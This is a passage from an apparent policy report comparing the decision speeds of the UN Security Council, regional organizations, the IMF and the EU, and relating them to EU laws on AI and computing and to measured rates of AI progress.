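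### Regional organizations and ties among ambassadors

Regional organizations send soldiers, police or civilian advisers to conflicts, often before the UN does. In *Time to React* (2014), the political scientist Heidi Hardt timed 61 such operations that the African Union (AU), the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran between 1991 and 2009. She measured the time from the host government's or the UN's request for an operation to its start on the ground. According to The Global Observatory's review of the book, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), the AU was fastest, with an average of 3.8 months, and the EU slowest, with 6 months.

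The result is surprising because the EU has far more money and military equipment than the AU. Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors and concluded that personal ties largely explain the difference. AU ambassadors did much of their bargaining in hallways and at dinner parties, and many considered one another friends. Ambassadors on the EU's equivalent committee spent their time in one formal meeting after another. Hardt's article *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer* also attributes the EU's slowness to its highly formal culture.

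This explanation fits the transaction-cost view of EU decisions, in which governments lose time finding out what the others will accept, because friends can simply ask each other. One of Hardt's cases concerns the OSCE's mission in Kosovo, which Serbia threatened to end after Kosovo declared independence in 2008. The Serbian ambassador had become friends with other female ambassadors at a regular lunch, and she pressed her government to let the mission continue. The case shows that a personal tie can change a government's position, but not that it can speed up the launch of a mission.

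The statistical evidence is weaker than the interview evidence. It compares the cultures of only four organizations, which also differ in other ways. The AU's Peace and Security Council has 15 members and can fall back on a two-thirds vote, whereas EU operations need unanimity among all member states. Fewer governments and a lower threshold could make the AU faster even if its ambassadors disliked one another.

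The Global Observatory also objects that Hardt did not control for the type of operation. A government will probably think longer about sending an armed force than about sending a few civilian advisers, so an organization that sends more soldiers will look slower. The AU and the EU differ by only 2.2 months, and the sample has about 15 operations per organization, so a few difficult cases could produce much of the gap.

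Hardt's measure includes both the time taken to decide and the time from the decision to the first arrivals, which makes it hard to tell how long each takes. Three studies of the UN divide the process into stages.

### How soon the Security Council discusses a civil war

The UN Security Council has 15 members. Five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto its resolutions. The other ten are elected for two-year terms. The Council cannot authorize a peace operation until it has put the conflict on its agenda by holding a formal meeting about it. Any UN member can request such a meeting. If Council members disagree, nine votes are enough to add the conflict to the agenda, and the veto does not apply.

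In *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*, Binder and Golub (2020) measured this first step as the time from when a civil conflict becomes active, meaning at least 25 deaths in a year, to the Council's first formal meeting about it. They followed 276 episodes of fighting in 145 conflicts from 1990 through 2016.

Just under 30% of the episodes reached the agenda. The Council met on Libya within six days in 2011, but it took about twenty years to address the war between northern and southern Sudan. The average wait was just over three years. It was calculated as if the Council had met on the day the data ended for every conflict still waiting then, the same error as entering the invented proposal G at 36 months. Binder and Golub point out that this makes the average too low. The longest waits they report, of over 27 years, must all belong to conflicts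 that were still waiting, because the data cover only 27 years.

Their Cox models avoid this error by treating such conflicts as censored. But they also censor a conflict when the fighting dies down. This could bias the estimates, because the Council may well be less interested in a war that is about to end.

The table gives some of their estimates. Each compares the rate at which otherwise similar conflicts reach the agenda.

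| Characteristic | Change in the rate |
|---|---|
| A permanent member borders the country | −80% |
| Two or more permanent members are its allies | About −70% |
| Permanent members sell it more arms (one standard deviation) | −89% |
| An elected member borders the country | −40% |
| Four or more elected members are its allies | +214% |
| 212 more civilians die in a year (one standard deviation) | +67% |
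| Elected members are more divided (one standard deviation) | −35% |

Permanent members of the Security Council cannot veto the agenda, yet conflicts in which they have a stake reach it much more slowly. One likely reason is that the other members see little point in a meeting if a veto will block any resolution that follows. The permanent members can also offer favors or make threats to prevent a discussion, but they do not always succeed. The Council discussed Zimbabwe in 2005 and Myanmar in 2006 although China and Russia voted against putting them on the agenda.

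The elected members' alliances have the opposite effect. Binder and Golub suggest that a small ally wants the UN to share the cost of dealing with the conflict, while a great power wants to keep the UN out of its sphere of influence. Elected members seem to behave more like great powers when the fighting is in a neighboring country, but this result is not significant in every version of the model.

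Council members also hold informal talks behind closed doors, so they discuss some conflicts before they hold a formal meeting on them. The measured wait may therefore include periods of discussion that left no public record.

### Whether disagreement keeps conflicts off the agenda

Binder and Golub measured disagreement among Security Council members by how differently they vote in the UN General Assembly. Conflicts reached the agenda more slowly when the elected members were more divided, and this effect lasted throughout the wait. Division among the permanent members mattered only at first. Its effect disappeared after 18 days in one model, and after about six weeks or three and a half months in others.

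These results resemble the EU findings on distances between governments, and the measure has a similar weakness. It gives each group only one value per year, so the estimates depend on 27 different values rather than 276.

*Selective Attention*, a study of the Council's deliberations on armed conflicts from 1989 to 2019, found instead that conflicts on which members' interests diverge are more likely to reach the agenda. Both findings can be true, partly because *Selective Attention* studied which conflicts the Council discusses, whereas Binder and Golub studied how soon it discusses them. Members who vote differently on most subjects may also take longer to agree on anything, including a meeting. But when they back opposite sides in a particular war, each has a reason to raise it.

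### From the first meeting to an authorized operation

In *Where do Peacekeepers go?*, Kroeker (2023) measured the time from the UN Security Council's first formal public meeting on each of ten conflicts to the authorization of the first peace operation, whether the UN or someone else carried it out.

The ten times averaged 25.5 months, but Burundi, at eight years, and the Central African Republic, at more than six, accounted for two-thirds of the total. The median was about 11 months. The fastest was Abyei, a region that both Sudan and South Sudan claim, where the Council authorized an operation in 27 days.

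All ten conflicts in the sample eventually received an operation. Kroeker counts 42 civil conflicts that reached the agenda after the Cold War, 20 of which had not received one. Like studies of adopted EU laws, the sample therefore leaves out cases where no decision was reached.

Kroeker's theory is that the kind of debate affects the delay. If governments already know what they want, public meetings only reveal their positions, and bargaining can start at once. If they still have to work out what the problem is and which principles apply, they will argue for longer. Guinea-Bissau and Ivory Coast fit this theory. The Council held no substantive public debate on either and authorized operations after about six weeks. On Burundi, where the delay was eight years, members and other speakers gave 121 speeches. But a longer delay leaves more time for speeches, so the long debate on Burundi may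 be a result of the delay, and ten conflicts are too few to tell.

### From authorization to troops on the ground

The UN has no army, so after the Council authorizes an operation, member states have to offer troops, prepare them and get them to the country. *Only as fast as its troop contributors* (Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman, 2021) studies this stage in 28 UN missions from 1991 to 2015. It counts from authorization, so it measures only the time to act.

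They followed troops in units of 100 from the same country. In the UN mission in Sudan, for example, Egypt had 9 soldiers in place after three months, 98 after five and 173 in the sixth month. Its first unit therefore counts as deployed in that month, and the other 73 soldiers count toward the second unit.

The median time for a mission's units ranged from one month for a mission in Somalia to more than a year for the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These figures somewhat understate how long the UN takes to fill its missions, because they omit troops that never came and the few units that took more than three years.

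Deploying a mission can take as long as authorizing it. In half of the conflicts Kroeker studied, authorization came in less than 11 months, and in the slowest missions half of the troops took longer than that to arrive. The mission in Abyei was authorized quickly and was also among the six fastest to deploy. A study that measures only the time to the Council's vote would miss a large part of the delay in a case like the Congo.

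Most of what Lundgren and colleagues found concerns the countries that send the troops:

- Countries whose parliament must approve foreign deployments had a 26% lower deployment rate, which lengthened the median time from four months to six. Norway's government can send troops on its own authority, and its average was four months. Sweden usually needs a parliamentary vote, and its average was over a year.
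- Countries that had taken in refugees from the conflict had a 65% higher rate, though this advantage faded after about eight months. The number of refugees made no difference.
- Countries that spend little on each soldier deployed faster. The UN pays every country the same amount, $1,428 per soldier per month, which is worth more to a poorly funded army.

The effect of parliamentary approval was clearest after the researchers removed outlying cases, and weaker in the full data. The comparison of Norway and Sweden is useful because the two countries are alike in many other ways, but it is only one pair.

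The link between low spending per soldier and fast UN deployment mostly disappeared after 2000. In a model by Lundgren and colleagues that separates the periods, the coefficient for spending per soldier is −0.33 before 2000 and −0.09 for later missions (−0.33 + 0.24). Many of the main contributors had become richer by then, and the payments mattered less to them. Lundgren and colleagues suggest that the UN could speed up deployment by improving its financial incentives, but their estimates make this less promising.

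Deployment has also slowed, despite repeated attempts at reform. With other factors held constant, the deployment rate was 39% lower in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and 63% lower in the 2010s. A study from Providing for Peacekeeping mentions recommended response times of 30 to 90 days, and some states now promise to deploy units within 60 days of a request. According to the United Nations, eleven units have deployed under that scheme. These promises can help to start a mission, but national approvals and preparations still delay the rest of the deployment.

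### How fast the IMF lends in a crisis

The IMF lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. Its main tool in a short-term crisis is the stand-by arrangement, which lets a country draw money up to a fixed limit over 12 to 18 months. *The Response Speed of the International Monetary Fund* (Mody and Saravia, 2013) measured the time from the start of a currency crisis to the start of such an arrangement, for the years 1977 to 2004.

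They dated crises with an index of pressure on the currency:

I = Δe/e − (σₑ/σᵣ)·(ΔR/R)

Here e is the price of foreign currency and R is the country's reserves. Δe/e and ΔR/R are their monthly percentage changes, and σₑ and σᵣ are the standard deviations of those changes. The index rises when the currency loses value or the central bank uses up its reserves. A crisis begins when the index is at least one standard deviation above the country's average.

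About 200 of the 300 arrangements followed a crisis within two years. For these, the median time from crisis to loan was 17 months, or 12 months under a stricter definition that required 1.5 standard deviations. The median fell from 19 months in 1977–1986 to 15 months afterwards.

These medians depend heavily on the method. Mody and Saravia had no record of which crisis led to which loan, so they looked back 24 months from each loan and took the earliest crisis in that window. Suppose that crises had nothing to do with loans and occurred at random, with a fixed chance p each month. For two-thirds of the loans to have a crisis in the previous 24 months,

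1 − (1 − p)²⁴ = 2/3

which gives a p of about 4.5%. The earliest crisis in the window would then typically come about nine months into it, or 15 months before the loan. If crises were rarer, most windows would contain only one, at a random point, and the median would approach 12 months.

Chance alone would therefore produce medians of 12 to 15 months, close to the published ones. Crises and loans are certainly connected, but a figure of 17 months reflects the two-year window more than the speed of the IMF.

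The comparisons between crises are more informative because every crisis has a window of the same length. Countries in more severe crises were more likely to receive a loan and received it sooner. This pattern would not arise by chance. Countries with political ties to the United States, the largest shareholder, got a faster response mainly in major crises. Until the mid-1980s, democracies took longer than other governments to agree to a loan, but after that they took less time. About a third of the countries that received a loan after a crisis already had an arrangement in place when the crisis began, so they had less need to hurry.

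### How much of that time is negotiation

The months between a crisis and a loan include the time a government spends deciding whether to ask for help, which the IMF does not control. *The Money is in the Mission* (Ferry and Zeitz, 2022) examines the negotiations separately. IMF staff negotiate the loan's terms in the borrowing country, on missions that usually last about two weeks. Once IMF staff and the government agree, the IMF's Executive Board almost always approves the loan.

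Ferry and Zeitz collected mission dates for 731 programs that the IMF approved between 1985 and 2020. The average program needed 21 days of talks, and 55% of programs needed two or more missions. Elapsed time can be much longer than the number of days spent in talks. Gabon's 2017 program took 27 days of negotiation spread over 72 calendar days, with talks on 26–27 January, 14–28 February and 29 March–7 April.

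Ferry and Zeitz prefer to count IMF missions because a mission can easily stay a few more days in the country, whereas a return trip months later suggests that the two sides could not agree. Countries that mattered more to the IMF's major shareholders needed fewer missions, as did countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Governments that faced stronger political constraints at home needed more. Longer talks did not clearly lead to larger loans or easier conditions.

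### Whether the EU findings recur

None of these studies can repeat the main EU test, which compares similar decisions under majority voting and unanimity. The Security Council used the same rule for its agenda throughout the period that Binder and Golub studied. The organizations Hardt studied have different rules, but also different members, budgets and missions. The evidence that voting rules affect speed therefore still comes mostly from the EU.

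In the EU, the possibility of a majority vote seems to make reluctant governments compromise early. In the UN Security Council, the possibility of a later veto seems to discourage members from starting at all, even though nine votes would be enough to do so. Both cases suggest that governments look ahead to the next stage, so the voting rule for a stage is a poor guide to how long that stage takes.

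The finding that an additional body with a veto causes delay recurs more clearly. National parliaments delayed UN deployments, much as the European Parliament's new veto delayed the Council of the EU. Domestic constraints also lengthened talks with the IMF, and in all three cases negotiators had to satisfy someone outside the negotiations.

UN missions with more contributing countries deployed only slightly more slowly, and the difference was not statistically significant. But this is a weak comparison with EU enlargement, because one country can deploy its troops without every other contributor's consent.

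More severe crises went with faster decisions at the Security Council and the IMF, just as crises went with faster EU lawmaking. Conflicts with more civilian deaths reached the Security Council sooner, and countries in deeper currency crises got IMF loans sooner. The refugee result also resembles the contrast between the EU's responses to the pandemic and to the refugee crisis of 2015, since governments acted faster when the problem had reached them. But Binder and Golub found that Council members' interests had a much stronger effect than the number of deaths. Across all 28 missions, Lundgren and colleagues found no clear link between battle deaths and how quickly UN troops were deployed. When they left out the mission to Ethiopia and Eritrea, whose war was by far the deadliest in the sample, more deaths went with slower deployment.

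A fast response can be a poor one. The Global Observatory questions whether a battalion that arrives in record time is much use if some of its soldiers have no rifles. Eijking (2026) argues in *Time frames* that experts who have to supply knowledge quickly in a crisis produce a different kind of expertise from those who do not. The EU's hurried proposals raise the same concern about quality, which studies of duration cannot resolve.

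### Why the times do not form a ranking

The table compares decision times in these organizations with those for recent EU laws. It also includes one case from the World Health Organization (WHO). Busby, Grépin and Youde (2016) report in *Ebola* that the WHO officially learned of Ebola cases in Guinea in March 2014 and declared an international emergency in early August.

| Body and source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Sample | Time |
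|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council (Binder and Golub) | Conflict becomes active | First formal meeting | 276 episodes, 1990–2016 | Mean just over 3 years; under 30% got there |
| UN Security Council (Kroeker) | First formal public meeting | First operation authorized | 10 conflicts | Median 11 months, mean 25.5 |
| UN missions (Lundgren and colleagues) | Authorization | Arrival of each 100 troops | 28 missions, 1991–2015 | Mission medians from 1 month to over a year |
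| African Union (Hardt, in The Global Observatory) | Request for an operation | Operation begins | Part of 61 operations, 1991–2009 | Mean 3.8 months |
| EU peace operations (Hardt, in The Global Observatory) | Request for an operation | Operation begins | Part of the same 61 | Mean 6 months |
| IMF (Mody and Saravia) | Currency crisis | Loan arrangement | About 200 loans, 1977–2004 | Median 17 months |
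| IMF (Ferry and Zeitz) | Only days of talks count | Only days of talks count | Programs approved 1985–2020 | Mean 21 days |
| WHO (Busby and colleagues) | Official notification | Emergency declared | One outbreak, 2014 | Over 4 months |
| EU laws (European Parliament) | Commission proposal | Signature | 415 laws, 2019–2024 | Mean 20 months |

It would be wrong to conclude that the African Union is five times as fast as the EU's legislature, or that the IMF needs only three weeks to respond to a crisis. The clocks measure different parts of the process. An invented conflict shows how much this matters:

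| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2001 | The conflict becomes active |
| January 2002 | The Security Council holds its first formal meeting on it |
| July 2002 | The government asks for a peace operation |
| September 2002 | The Council authorizes one |
| November 2002 | The first troops arrive |
| March 2003 | Half of the troops have arrived |

The decision time for this conflict is 12 months by Binder and Golub's measure, 8 by Kroeker's and 4 by Hardt's, and the median time for the troops is 6 months. All four figures describe the same response, which took 26 months from the first date to the last.

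*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025) proposes a common framework that separately measures how long an organization takes to recognize a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. It also considers how precise and how binding the measures are. This would help when comparing the four months for a WHO emergency declaration with the 20 months for an EU law, because the declaration recognizes a crisis but does not in itself send doctors or money, while the law binds 27 countries.

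The samples also differ in which failures they exclude. Binder and Golub include conflicts that the Council never discussed, whereas the times for peace operations and IMF loans come only from cases in which help arrived. If 30% of conflicts reach the agenda and about half of those receive an operation, roughly 15% of all conflicts go through both stages, and the average deployment time leaves out the rest. This figure is rough because Binder and Golub count episodes of fighting and Kroeker counts whole conflicts.

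Comparisons also depend on whether they use means or medians. For Kroeker's ten conflicts, the mean decision time is more than twice the median, a larger difference than the one between the AU and the EU.

Comparisons within a single row or a single study avoid most of these problems. Hardt timed the AU and the EU the same way, so they can be compared if their operations were similar. Countries with and without parliamentary approval can also be compared, because they faced the same UN requests. To compare the Security Council with the EU's legislature in the same way, researchers would need to time both from the first sign of a problem, which none of the studies above did for EU laws.

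## What the measured times imply for frontier AI computing and deployment

The EU took between five months and more than three years to make its decisions on AI and computing. These decisions include rules for AI companies and plans for large shared computers, so they are more like the choices governments face over frontier AI (the most advanced systems) than decisions about peace operations or currency crises are.

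### Six EU decisions on AI and computing

Each duration in the table runs from the Commission's proposal to signature or, where Parliament only gave an opinion, to the Council's adoption. The last column shows how each duration compares with the 20-month average for laws of the 2019–2024 term.

| Decision | Parliament's role | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Days | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
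| AI Act | Veto | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 1,149 | 189% |
| Chips Act | Veto | 8 February 2022 | 13 September 2023 | 582 | 96% |
| Companion law to the Chips Act | Opinion | 8 February 2022 | 25 July 2023 | 532 | 87% |
| AI factories | Opinion | 24 January 2024 | 17 June 2024 | 145 | 24% |
| AI gigafactories | Opinion | 15 July 2025 | 16 January 2026 | 185 | 30% |
| New deadlines for the AI Act | Veto | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 231 | 38% |

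The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It took 38 months from proposal (Members' Research Service, 2021) to signature (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*), which places it in the slowest tenth of EU laws.

The Chips Act supports Europe's semiconductor industry and took almost exactly the average time. The Council approved it on 25 July 2023, according to European Sources Online. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1782* records that the Council adopted a companion law the same day, on the partnership that funds chip research. Parliament had no veto over the companion law, so the Council could have passed it earlier but probably waited for the main act. This fits Kirpsza's finding that packages slow decisions.

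The next two decisions changed the mandate of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers. The first allowed it to set up "AI factories", centers where start-ups and researchers can train AI models on its machines (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The second added much larger "gigafactories".

These two are better compared with Häge's median for proposals that stayed under the consultation procedure after the Lisbon Treaty, which is 370 days to the Council's first decision. The 20-month average covers only laws that need Parliament's approval. The Council reached its first position on gigafactories after 147 days, still less than half the median.

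The three fastest decisions all amended existing laws. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking already had members, staff and voting rules when the Council gave it new tasks. Creating it had also been fairly quick. The Commission proposed it in January 2018, and the Council adopted the founding regulation between eight and nine months later, on 28 September.

### How the AI Act changed while it was pending

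The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use. It banned some uses, and it placed strict requirements on high-risk ones and only transparency duties on others. This works for a program that screens job applications, but a general-purpose model can screen applications, write software and answer medical questions, so no single category fits it.

The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI to its position in December 2022, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In June 2023 Parliament went further, with layered rules for general-purpose models, including generative ones like ChatGPT. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The final law has specific rules for general-purpose models and stricter rules for those whose "high-impact capabilities" could pose a systemic risk.

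If the AI Act had taken the average 20 months, Parliament and the Council would have signed it in December 2022, the month the Council actually settled its opening position. It might have included the Council's provisions on general-purpose AI, but not the rules Parliament proposed six months later. In this case, the slow procedure kept the law from being out of date when it passed.

The EU could also have passed a simpler law first and amended it later. An average law followed by an amendment as quick as the 2026 one would have taken about 28 months in total, ten months less than the AI Act took. But the 2026 amendment mostly postponed existing duties, and governments would probably have argued longer over new duties for developers of large models.

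Total duration therefore overstates how old a law's content is when it passes. The AI Act was signed 38 months after the Commission proposed it, but negotiators had settled its main terms only six months before signature. The wait between signature and application can also be long. Under the current timetable, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Slightly more than half of that time falls after signature.

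### A deadline that forced a decision

Those rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the "digital omnibus", a wider package of simplifications. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, says Parliament and the Council treated this part of the package with "utmost priority" because of the August date. The two institutions postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for AI built into products by 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028.

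Negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus on AI on 7 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* dates Parliament's vote to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. The law appeared in the *Official Journal* on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The old rules would have applied six days after that.

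Most EU negotiations have no such deadline, and the existing law stays in place until everyone agrees. Here, the existing law was about to become stricter automatically. Governments that wanted a postponement could not get it by waiting, so they had a strong reason to compromise. This suggests that a scheduled change in the rules can speed up a decision about AI, much as an approaching election does. But this is only one case, and a date is easier to change than a definition of high risk.

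### From a legal mandate to working computers

For shared computers, the law is an early step. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) refers to a commitment Commission President von der Leyen made at a summit in February 2025. The table follows the gigafactories from that commitment onward.

| Step | Date | Months since the announcement |
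|---|---|---|
| Announcement | February 2025 | 0 |
| Commission's proposal | 15 July 2025 | 5 |
| Adoption by the Council | 16 January 2026 | 11 |
| Call for tenders | 30 July 2026 | 18 |
| Deadlines listed for bids | 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027 | 22 and 24 |
| Planned start of operation | Mid-2028 | About 40 |

The legislative procedure takes up six of these 40 months. If the Council had adopted the law on the day of the proposal, and every later step had taken as long as now planned, the computers would start operating at the beginning of 2028.

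Officials tried to save time on the law. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) warned that the "intensity and length of negotiations" could delay its entry into force until 9 February 2026, which would have left governments less time to arrange their contributions from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The Council therefore voted in writing instead of waiting for a meeting, and dropped the usual twenty-day wait after publication. The law took effect on 20 January, 20 days sooner. The call for tenders, described in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), came 191 days later.

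Bidders also took longer than planned. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no offers had arrived and that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December. EuroHPC JU's official page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), now also lists a date in February 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported a plan to have the sites operating by mid-2028, which leaves at most about 17 months after the February date.

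Money may be a greater obstacle than the law. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the headline investment is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. Member states are expected to match that, and companies to pay most of the rest. Further EU funding depends on the next long-term budget, which any government can veto. The six months that the gigafactories law took therefore measure how fast the Council can give a body a new task, but are little evidence of how fast governments can pay for it.

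### Whether the computing laws were soon out of date

The Commission proposed to go beyond the law on AI factories 371 days after the law entered into force. It wrote that the most advanced AI factories would have up to 25,000 AI processors, enough only for "middle-range" models, and that the next generation of frontier models would need at least three to four times as many.

This is good evidence that a quick decision can still be overtaken. The Council took less than five months to decide on AI factories, so a faster procedure would not have prevented the problem. However, the Commission had an interest in presenting its new plan as necessary. Start-ups and researchers can also still train smaller models at the factories, and the Commission intends to link the two kinds of site.

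The gigafactories could face the same difficulty. The call for tenders asks for four sites with at least 75,000 processors each and three with at least 100,000. That is three to four times the size of the largest AI factories, the same range the Commission named a year earlier. The sites will not open for about two more years. But these numbers are minimums, and a processor bought in 2028 will do more than one bought in 2025. A law that defines a purpose and leaves the hardware to a later contract goes out of date more slowly than one that specifies the machines.

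### How fast AI improves in the meantime

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. It tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code in every test. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip.

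Their main measure compares a model with the best human attempt on the same problem, chosen from at least two by experts they recruited:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3.

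From 2023 to December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

The average EU law takes 20 months to adopt. Doubling about every three months, the multiplier would double 6.7 times in that period, growing about 100-fold. Laws under the urgent procedure take 1.7 months, in which the multiplier would grow about 1.5-fold.

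The hundredfold estimate is weak because the faster trend rests on less than a year of data. Applying it to 20 months assumes it will continue for about twice as long as anyone has observed it. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which implies between 16-fold and about 3,500-fold growth over 20 months. The earlier rate would give 2.7-fold growth.

The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, rose far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The next table applies both rates to some of the decision times above.

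| Decision time | Efficiency, doubling every 3.0 months | Efficiency, doubling every 5.0 months | Final results, doubling every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent law, 1.7 months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| AI factories, 4.8 months | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Gigafactories, 6.1 months | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average law, 20 months | 102 | 16 | 2.6 |

Both measures are correct, but they measure different things. A model that reaches an expert's result in one hour instead of ten is ten times as efficient, but its result is no better than the expert's. Readers could mistake a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of AI research, in the time the EU takes to adopt one law, for a hundredfold gain in the capability of AI systems, which the data do not support.

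The problems in TasteVal also leave out much of real AI research. They come with a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier roughly halved. The models did not have to choose which problem to work on. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified introduced a component new to the literature. Other features could make the estimates too low. For example, a model's attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

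Even without extrapolation, the record shows that some AI abilities have already changed greatly in the time it takes to pass a single slow law. The measured multiplier rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 in June 2023 and Opus 5.5 in 2026, a period roughly as long as the AI Act took to pass.

AI scores on reasoning tests have also risen quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every puzzle environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). These results came eight months apart, about as long as the EU took to change the AI Act's deadlines.

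These scores show that an AI ability can go from nearly absent to nearly complete within one legislative procedure. If a law had assumed in March that AI could not do something, that assumption could have been false by November. The scores do not give a growth rate, because a test score cannot rise above 100%.

### When faster AI makes a decision obsolete

Rapid progress makes a decision obsolete only if the decision depends on what is changing. A rule that lists the dangerous abilities of current models may need revision within months, but one that requires developers to test each new model and report the results can last much longer, because it also applies to later models.

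Computers are different because AI progress could make a decision to build a gigafactory more valuable. In TasteVal, a model with twice the multiplier gets the same result in half the time on the same hardware. If AI systems choose experiments better, each hour on a gigafactory's machines becomes more productive. Progress could also strengthen competitors that already have larger machines, which would make the delay more harmful without making the decision wrong.

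Delay matters most if AI development accelerates. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI might automate AI research. This moved the model's median forecast for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Still, a government that planned its laws around the later date would lose 1.6 years if the earlier one were right, nearly as long as the EU takes to pass an average law.

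### Which measured times fit which decisions

Governments would have to make several kinds of decisions to develop or control frontier AI together, and the 20-month average is a good estimate for only one kind.

| AI decision | Closest measured decision | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| New duties for AI companies | EU law with Parliament's veto | 20 months on average; 38 for the AI Act |
| Founding a joint computing project | Founding the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking | 8 to 9 months |
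| Giving an existing project a new task | AI factories and gigafactories | 5 to 6 months |
| Funding it from the EU's long-term budget | Spending programs at early second reading | 39 months on average |
| A narrow emergency measure | EU law under the urgent procedure | 1.7 months on average |
| Approving one deployment | IMF loan talks before the Executive Board's vote | 21 days of talks on average |

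The founding of EuroHPC is probably a best case, because its European members had already accepted the EU's treaties, majority voting and courts. A joint AI project that included countries outside the EU might need a new treaty and ratification by each national parliament, and none of the studies in the earlier sections measured how long that takes. The nine months are better treated as a lower limit for such a project than as a forecast.

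Approving a deployment means deciding whether a particular AI system may be used, perhaps only for certain purposes. An executive board applies existing rules to one case, and its staff prepare the vote, while a legislature has to write general rules and bargain over every article. The time the EU takes to pass laws is therefore a very poor guide to how long a board would take to vote on a deployment.

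The IMF's Executive Board is closer, because it almost always approves what the staff have negotiated. If an AI system could be reviewed in 21 days, efficiency would grow by about 17% during the review at the recent rate. But the 21 days leave out the gaps between missions. Gabon's talks were spread over 72 days, in which efficiency would grow by 73%. Testing an AI system is a different task from negotiating a loan, and no study has timed an intergovernmental board that approves AI deployments, so these figures are only an indication of what might be possible.

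A standing body does not guarantee speed either. Under the same rules, the UN Security Council took up some civil wars within days and others only after many years. Countries that must consult their parliaments before sending troops to the UN deploy them more slowly, so an AI board might also be slower if its members had to consult their parliaments before each vote.

Whether a slow vote hurts developers or the public depends largely on whether developers may deploy a system before the board decides. Suppose that a board takes six months to decide about a dangerous system. If developers need its approval first, the system stays out of use for those six months, which hurts the developer and those who would have benefited from the system. If they may deploy the system until the board forbids it, the delay hurts those whom the system harms during the same six months. A government that is content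 with the situation before the vote can also gain by stalling.

### What delay costs and what it buys

Some AI researchers see slow governance as a danger in itself. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that institutions need technical expertise and the authority to act quickly, because inflexible laws will soon be outdated. They propose rules that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain abilities and relax if progress slows.

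Their proposal would move the slow part of a decision earlier. Legislators would still need months or years to agree on the abilities and the measures, but they would not have to start again with each new model. The AI Act already works partly this way, because its stricter rules apply to any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, including models that did not exist in 2024. The weakness is that someone must choose the right abilities in advance and measure them reliably. That choice matters a lot because, given the two TasteVal trends, a trigger based on efficiency would go off long before one based on final results.

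In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI across society. They expect adoption to take decades because people and organizations change slowly. If they are right, many laws can take 20 months without coming too late. The argument is strongest for uses in hospitals, courts or schools, because these institutions must first adopt a system. It is weaker for AI research inside a few companies, or for a system that one malicious user could use to harm many people, because neither requires wide adoption.

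The time spent on a law can also improve it, and a faster process may skip some steps. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the gigafactories proposal, saying that the amendment was too targeted to need one, although the plan aims at tens of billions of euros of investment. It did consult governments, companies and investors, and had called for expressions of interest from potential builders. Parliament supported the plan by 604 votes to 37 but had no power to change the text. In its report on the 2019–2024 term, when there were many emergencies, Parliament accepts that speedy action "sometimes compromised full democratic scrutiny".

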